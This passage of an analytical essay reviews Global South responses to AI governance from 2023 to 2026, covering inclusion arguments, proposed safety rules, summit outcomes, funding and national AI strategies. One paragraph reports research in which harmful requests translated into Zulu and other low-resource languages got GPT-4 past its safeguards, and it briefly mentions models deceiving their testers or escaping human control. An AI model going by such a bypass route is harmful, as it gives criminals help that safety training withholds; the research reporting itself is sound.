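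A free download also doesn't settle the older question of dependence. It has a real advantage over a rented service, because a country keeps the file even if relations with the supplier sour. But a company that publishes this year's model may decide to sell next year's, or its government may make that decision for it. An open-weight model does give engineers in Nairobi or Lilongwe something to take apart, as Hyundai's engineers did with other companies' cars, provided that someone employs them to do it.

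## Replies from researchers and governments of the Global South, from 2023

In the autumn of 2023, while Britain prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, most international talks on AI took place in groups of mainly rich countries, such as the G7 and the OECD. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, Adan urged officials in those countries to include more governments. The essay was one of the earliest replies to the charge of omission, and it appeared on the blog of GovAI, which was part of the group facing that charge.

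### Adan's case for a larger table

Adan began with the arguments for keeping meetings small. A few similar governments can agree faster than a large and varied group. Nearly all the most advanced AI comes from a handful of countries, so common rules among them would remove much of the danger. Rules made in a small group can also spread. A minimum tax on multinational companies, for example, started in the OECD and the G20 and then won the support of more than 130 countries.

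She gave five reasons for inclusion. AI capabilities spread as they get cheaper, so a small club will eventually need everyone else's cooperation, and a single country that lets someone publish software for designing biological weapons could endanger all the others. Governments that take part early are more likely to stay committed. Those left out may join a rival group, and China was already courting them. Experts in the Global South know things that Northern experts may not, including how data labelling works. Finally, AI products affect people everywhere, so it is wrong to deny most of the world's governments a say. Only this last reason concerns what rich countries owe others, while the first four describe what they stand to gain, which makes sense in an essay addressed to their officials.

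Adan also warned that stressing the risks of "technology proliferation" could create mistrust, because other governments might see this focus as opposed to economic development. The Non-Aligned Movement's long dispute with nuclear suppliers supports her warning, though she did not mention it.

The minimum tax would have supported her argument better than the examples she used. Kenya and Nigeria refused to sign that deal in 2021, and in November 2023 developing countries outvoted rich ones at the UN, by 125 to 48, to start work on a tax convention there. She instead blamed exclusion for the failure of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, but opposition within rich countries did much to defeat both. France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting treaty in 2012.

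### What Southern governments could do about extreme risks

That December, Adan went further in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), written with two colleagues from the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa. They accepted that AI pursuing the wrong goals could cause a global catastrophe, but criticized researchers who shared this fear for studying mainly the United States, China and Europe, as if nobody else could affect the outcome.

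A developer might, for instance, train a dangerous model in India. The country had 18 national supercomputers, one of them ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft each planned more than a gigawatt of data centres there. Abungu and her co-authors proposed a duty to report large training runs, and to pause a run if the model showed dangerous abilities. Inspectors could also make random visits to data centres. A government can adopt such rules cheaply, and they would give it something to offer in negotiations, but they would do little for a country with no large data centres. In the index of AI capacity that the researchers used, Kenya came last of 62 countries, and Malawi did not appear.

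The researchers also wanted governments to set a higher minimum wage for data labellers and make companies provide more psychological support. They expected this to protect workers and to raise the cost of training models on human feedback, which might slow the development of dangerous AI. The effect on cost is doubtful, because OpenAI's Kenyan contracts cost very little compared with training a leading model. A company could have paid ten times as much without much trouble, and Abungu and colleagues concede that the richest companies might absorb the expense. A company that did economise might also collect less human feedback, which is one of the main ways to make a model refuse harmful requests. The researchers assumed that no company would want to release a badly misaligned model. Better pay and care for labellers are worth having whether or not they slow the development of dangerous AI.

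Their suggestion of higher taxes on data work is harder to defend. They recognised that a poorer country might refuse to risk the jobs, and proposed that donors use aid and loan conditions to persuade it. Its government would then give up income at the request of its creditors to reduce a danger that companies elsewhere had created. Dependency theorists would readily have classified that arrangement as dependency.

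The African researchers were also worried about open models. They proposed that anyone adapting the most advanced ones should have to assess the risks and report them to a government agency, and should need permission to release a very capable version if the danger was severe or highly uncertain. Small developers would face lighter rules, but the proposals would still restrict the spread of AI, and a team in Nairobi adapting a strong model for nurses might have to comply with them.

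Abungu and colleagues were also uneasy that many governments had begun to describe highly capable AI as crucial to development. They took this narrative seriously because earlier ones had changed international agreements. India's insistence that poorer countries needed room to grow helped shape the Paris climate agreement of 2015. In 2001 African governments, facing the HIV epidemic, led a successful campaign for the World Trade Organization to confirm that countries could license cheap copies of patented medicines. Believing that AI is crucial to development might lead governments to support weak safety rules, relax privacy law and tolerate poor conditions for data labellers. The researchers therefore wanted officials to hear more about the risks, for example at training conferences.

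The belief deserves scrutiny, but the researchers did not weigh the evidence for it. Their precedents also suggest a different use of influence. In both negotiations, developing countries demanded fairer terms and got some of what they wanted. With AI, the same governments might ask for access to the technology and offer reporting rules in return.

### Six dangers of highly capable AI

A year later, Abungu and four other co-authors wrote *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They used "highly capable AI" to mean AI that does economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected it within five to ten years. The paper addressed people in the Global South who regarded advanced AI as somebody else's problem.

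They described six dangers: lost export income, deadlier wars, longer-lasting dictatorships, mass manipulation, domination by Western culture, and AI that escapes human control and possibly causes human extinction. They relied heavily on Korinek and Stiglitz's work on wages and trade to explain the economic danger. By 2024, at least some writers on catastrophic risk were using development economics as a main part of their argument.

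In discussing war, the co-authors singled out poorer countries, as Smith and Neupane did, without treating the people there as a menace. They noted that Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017 alone, and they expected armed groups to get AI weapons from foreign backers, smugglers and the "proliferation of commercial systems". Three of the five co-authors had worked at the ILINA Program, and they feared for the people who would live through these wars.

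They are less convincing on manipulation. They inferred that people in the Global South would be easier to manipulate because surveys find more trust in AI in countries such as India and Brazil, and because literacy is lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in the world as a whole. But the people who report high trust may not be the people with low literacy. International surveys like these usually recruit respondents online, and in poorer countries people who are online tend to be better educated than average, so their answers are weak evidence of how much people who never finished school trust AI.

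### "Safety for whom?"

Others in the Global South thought the safety agenda focused on the wrong harms. In February 2025 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, launched a series of essays on AI safety from Africa, South-East Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Okolo (2025) introduced the series in *A new writing series*, complaining that safety discussions "disproportionately focused on speculative existential risks" and neglected present harms. She objected that developers test models on American law and history, and suggested also using West Africa's school-leaving examination and Thailand's medical licensing examination.

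Her complaint about priorities applies more to the new government safety institutes than to AI policy in general. Most of the ethical guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed called for fairness, and few came from people worried about extreme risks.

The contributors disagreed, as the transcript of Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) shows. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher, asked "Safety for whom?", called the safety movement a "technological theology" and wanted it to deal with present damage, such as data centres' use of water and electricity. Jam Kraprayoon wanted more attention to the most advanced models. Criminal networks already run huge scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia, and Kraprayoon expected AI to make their frauds cheaper and more persuasive. Western governments and AI companies could help by sharing defensive tools and computing credits.

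Grace Chege of the ILINA Program valued open models because they let African researchers study safety, but pointed out that a few foreign companies decide which models to release and may stop releasing them. Maia Levy Daniel, speaking on Latin America, doubted that "AI safety" translates perfectly into Spanish.

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, gave the clearest version of the objection. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and helps draft Kenya's AI policy, separated model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its testers or help make a weapon. Deployment risks come from how an institution uses the system. For example, a lender's software may reject market traders because they have no payslips, or a welfare office may cut off a family that has no way to appeal. Orembo called model risks legitimate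 concerns, but wrote that a model could pass every test for them and still do harm in Nairobi.

Many safety rules also depend on institutions that a country may lack. A company's published report on its model, for example, changes very little without journalists to read it, regulators to act on it and courts to hear complaints.

The work could be divided along the lines of Orembo's distinction. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen should give much the same result in London as in Nairobi, so one good institute can run it for everyone. But a translation tool may confuse an antibiotic with an insecticide in one language and not in another, so somebody has to check each language. The UN's new scientific panel has highlighted this error. Orembo proposed a regional safety institute under the African Union because few of Africa's 54 countries could afford their own. The proposal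 makes sense for people more worried about present harms and for those more worried about future catastrophes.

The two kinds of risk can also overlap. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated 520 harmful requests into Zulu and other languages that had received little attention in training. GPT-4 gave harmful help with 79 per cent of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in English. Because training had neglected these languages, criminals in any country could use them to get around the safeguards.

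### From Bletchley to Geneva

Governments mostly wanted to help write the rules and to have the means to build and use AI. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN. Attendance at international meetings has since grown quickly, while commitments have remained voluntary.

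| Meeting | Countries | What they agreed | Money or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 signed, with the European Union | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm | £80 million programme for AI in development, from Britain, Canada and others |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 signed the leaders' declaration and 27 the ministers' statement, each with the European Union | Closer work between safety institutes | £8.5 million in British research grants |
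| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signed, without the United States or Britain | AI should be inclusive and sustainable | $400 million pledged to a public-interest AI foundation |
| Kigali, April 2025 | 49 African states endorsed | A declaration on African AI development | Proposed fund of $60 billion |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 endorsed, with two organisations | Voluntary charter on the spread of AI | Platforms for sharing tools and examples |
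| Geneva, July 2026 | 163 sent delegations | No treaty, only a summary by the chairs | No fund |

Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia and Brazil signed the declaration at Bletchley. At Seoul, no low- or middle-income country signed the leaders' declaration, and several could sign only the ministers' statement. Participation also did little to protect countries from export restrictions. Kenya joined an international network of safety institutes in November 2024, and less than two months later American officials included it among the countries whose purchases of advanced chips they planned to cap.

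India was the first developing country to host a summit in the series. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that about 118 countries took part. Three more endorsed the declaration a few days later, bringing the total to 91, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India got "diffusion" into the title of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which encourages it, thirteen months after American officials had used the word in the title of a rule that limited it. But as Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) explains, governments only "took note" of the charter, a phrase diplomats use to avoid committing themselves.

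The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first of these meetings open to every government. More than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Orembo reports that a Pakistani delegate objected to a small group of countries and companies writing the safety standards, while a South African wanted rules that reflected conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that countries with most of the AI infrastructure also produce most of the evidence about its risks. In their summary on the UN Innovation Network's page *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw growing agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone", much the same view that Amsden and Lall had reached about factories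 decades earlier.

The Indian researchers Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, were pleased that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they questioned the organisers' assumption that more access to AI is good in itself, and asked who gains from "the proliferation of a brittle and risky technology". Like Frank, they warned of danger out of concern for the technology's recipients. They also found that participants in the talks seldom identified who was responsible for a harm and largely left out warfare and domestic surveillance. Many Southern governments buy surveillance systems, so including more governments does not guarantee that anyone will speak for the people being watched. The United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, did not take part.

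Rival groups have formed despite this wider attendance. China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Adan had predicted that exclusion would produce rival groups, but a government included in the UN's meetings can also join China's organisation, and may get better offers by doing both.

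### Where the money and chips came from

The £80 million announced at Bletchley is the clearest example of funding for poorer countries from the AI summits. Canada's International Development Research Centre, which had published Smith and Neupane's agenda in 2018, manages much of the resulting work. The foundation launched in Paris supports AI in the public interest but does not reserve its money for poorer countries.

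African leaders have set a much higher target of $60 billion for the Kigali fund, which Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe as a proposal to build infrastructure and reduce the risk of investing in young companies. That is about 2 per cent of the continent's annual output and 1,200 times what OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have committed to African clinics. In New Delhi the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for $3 billion for a global fund to build AI skills and computing capacity. His advisers had recommended such a fund in 2024, alongside the scientific panel and the Dialogue. Governments created the panel and the Dialogue, which cost little, and asked Guterres to look for voluntary finance for the fund.

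India paid for far more computing power. In 2024 its government approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion, which by late 2025 had arranged access to more than 38,000 advanced chips that start-ups and researchers could rent for less than a dollar an hour. Malawi has no such budget. The platforms agreed in New Delhi could still help it, since its health ministry could download a test that another country had designed for a medical model, but the ministry would need computing power from elsewhere to run the model.

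### Rules at home

These governments have achieved most through their own laws and strategies. Okolo and Raji counted 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and found that 38 of the African Union's 55 members had data protection laws covering automated processing. The African Union's continental strategy, adopted in 2024, covers computing infrastructure, skills and research, which make up much of what economists call absorptive capacity. Its list of risks includes unemployment, unequal access to AI, electronic waste and the loss of African knowledge, but loss of control over AI is not among the main categories.

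The Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a voluntary guide in 2024 with case studies and forms that companies can use to assess their own systems. It sorts AI into three levels of risk and asks for more human control as the risk rises. In a declaration at Santiago in 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments took a human rights approach based on UNESCO's principles. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Argentina follow the European Union in setting stricter duties for riskier systems. Smith and Neupane had warned against importing Northern rules unchanged, and a country with few inspectors may struggle to enforce such rules. Brazil, however, debated its bill for three years with many of the people it would affect.

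Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, but as of July 2025 none of them had signed it.

Okolo and Raji mainly describe what these documents contain. Few of the measures are old enough to show results, and most are not binding. Fiji did not expect to have a national AI framework until 2027. A strategy can guide a ministry that has money and staff, but in a poorer country it may only list what the ministry hopes a donor will fund.

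### Did the research questions change?

The subjects of intergovernmental meetings have changed a great deal. The British summit had "safety" in its title, the Paris summit "action" and the New Delhi summit "impact". In Geneva, the organisers put opportunities and access ahead of safety and human rights. Southern governments wanted much of this, but so did others. France hoped to attract investment, and the Trump administration was hostile to safety rules. The change therefore does not prove that poorer countries gained influence, and Png's "paradox of participation" could apply even to a meeting with 163 delegations.

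*Voice and Access in AI*, a 2024 Oxford report by Adan, Abungu, Okolo and others, examined how poorer countries could take part in developing and governing AI. People who disagreed about existential risk could evidently agree on this subject. In 2025 GovAI published a report on sharing AI's benefits. Dafoe's 2018 agenda had covered such questions in a few sentences.

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley is a less encouraging example. Countries including Kenya, Nigeria, India and Brazil nominated advisers, and Okolo was one of the writers. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, had a section on the global divide in AI research and development. For the second, in February 2026, the editors narrowed the scope to risks from the most advanced capabilities, and the divide no longer had its own section. The UN panel has since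 taken up the subject. According to Orembo, its preliminary report found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South because of weak infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. An international body is now covering the subject, but this also allows specialists in extreme risks to leave it to others.

Funders have changed less. Abungu and colleagues noted that in September 2023 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, was recruiting governance specialists, preferably with expertise in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China. In 2025 the foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in six areas of AI governance. None was about development, though a study of what would persuade Brazil or Kenya to accept inspections could fit under the area of international governance.

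The British grants announced at Seoul were for research on protecting society from AI, a subject broad enough to include Orembo's lenders and welfare offices. Applicants had to be based in Britain, so a team in Nairobi could take part only as the partner of a British one.
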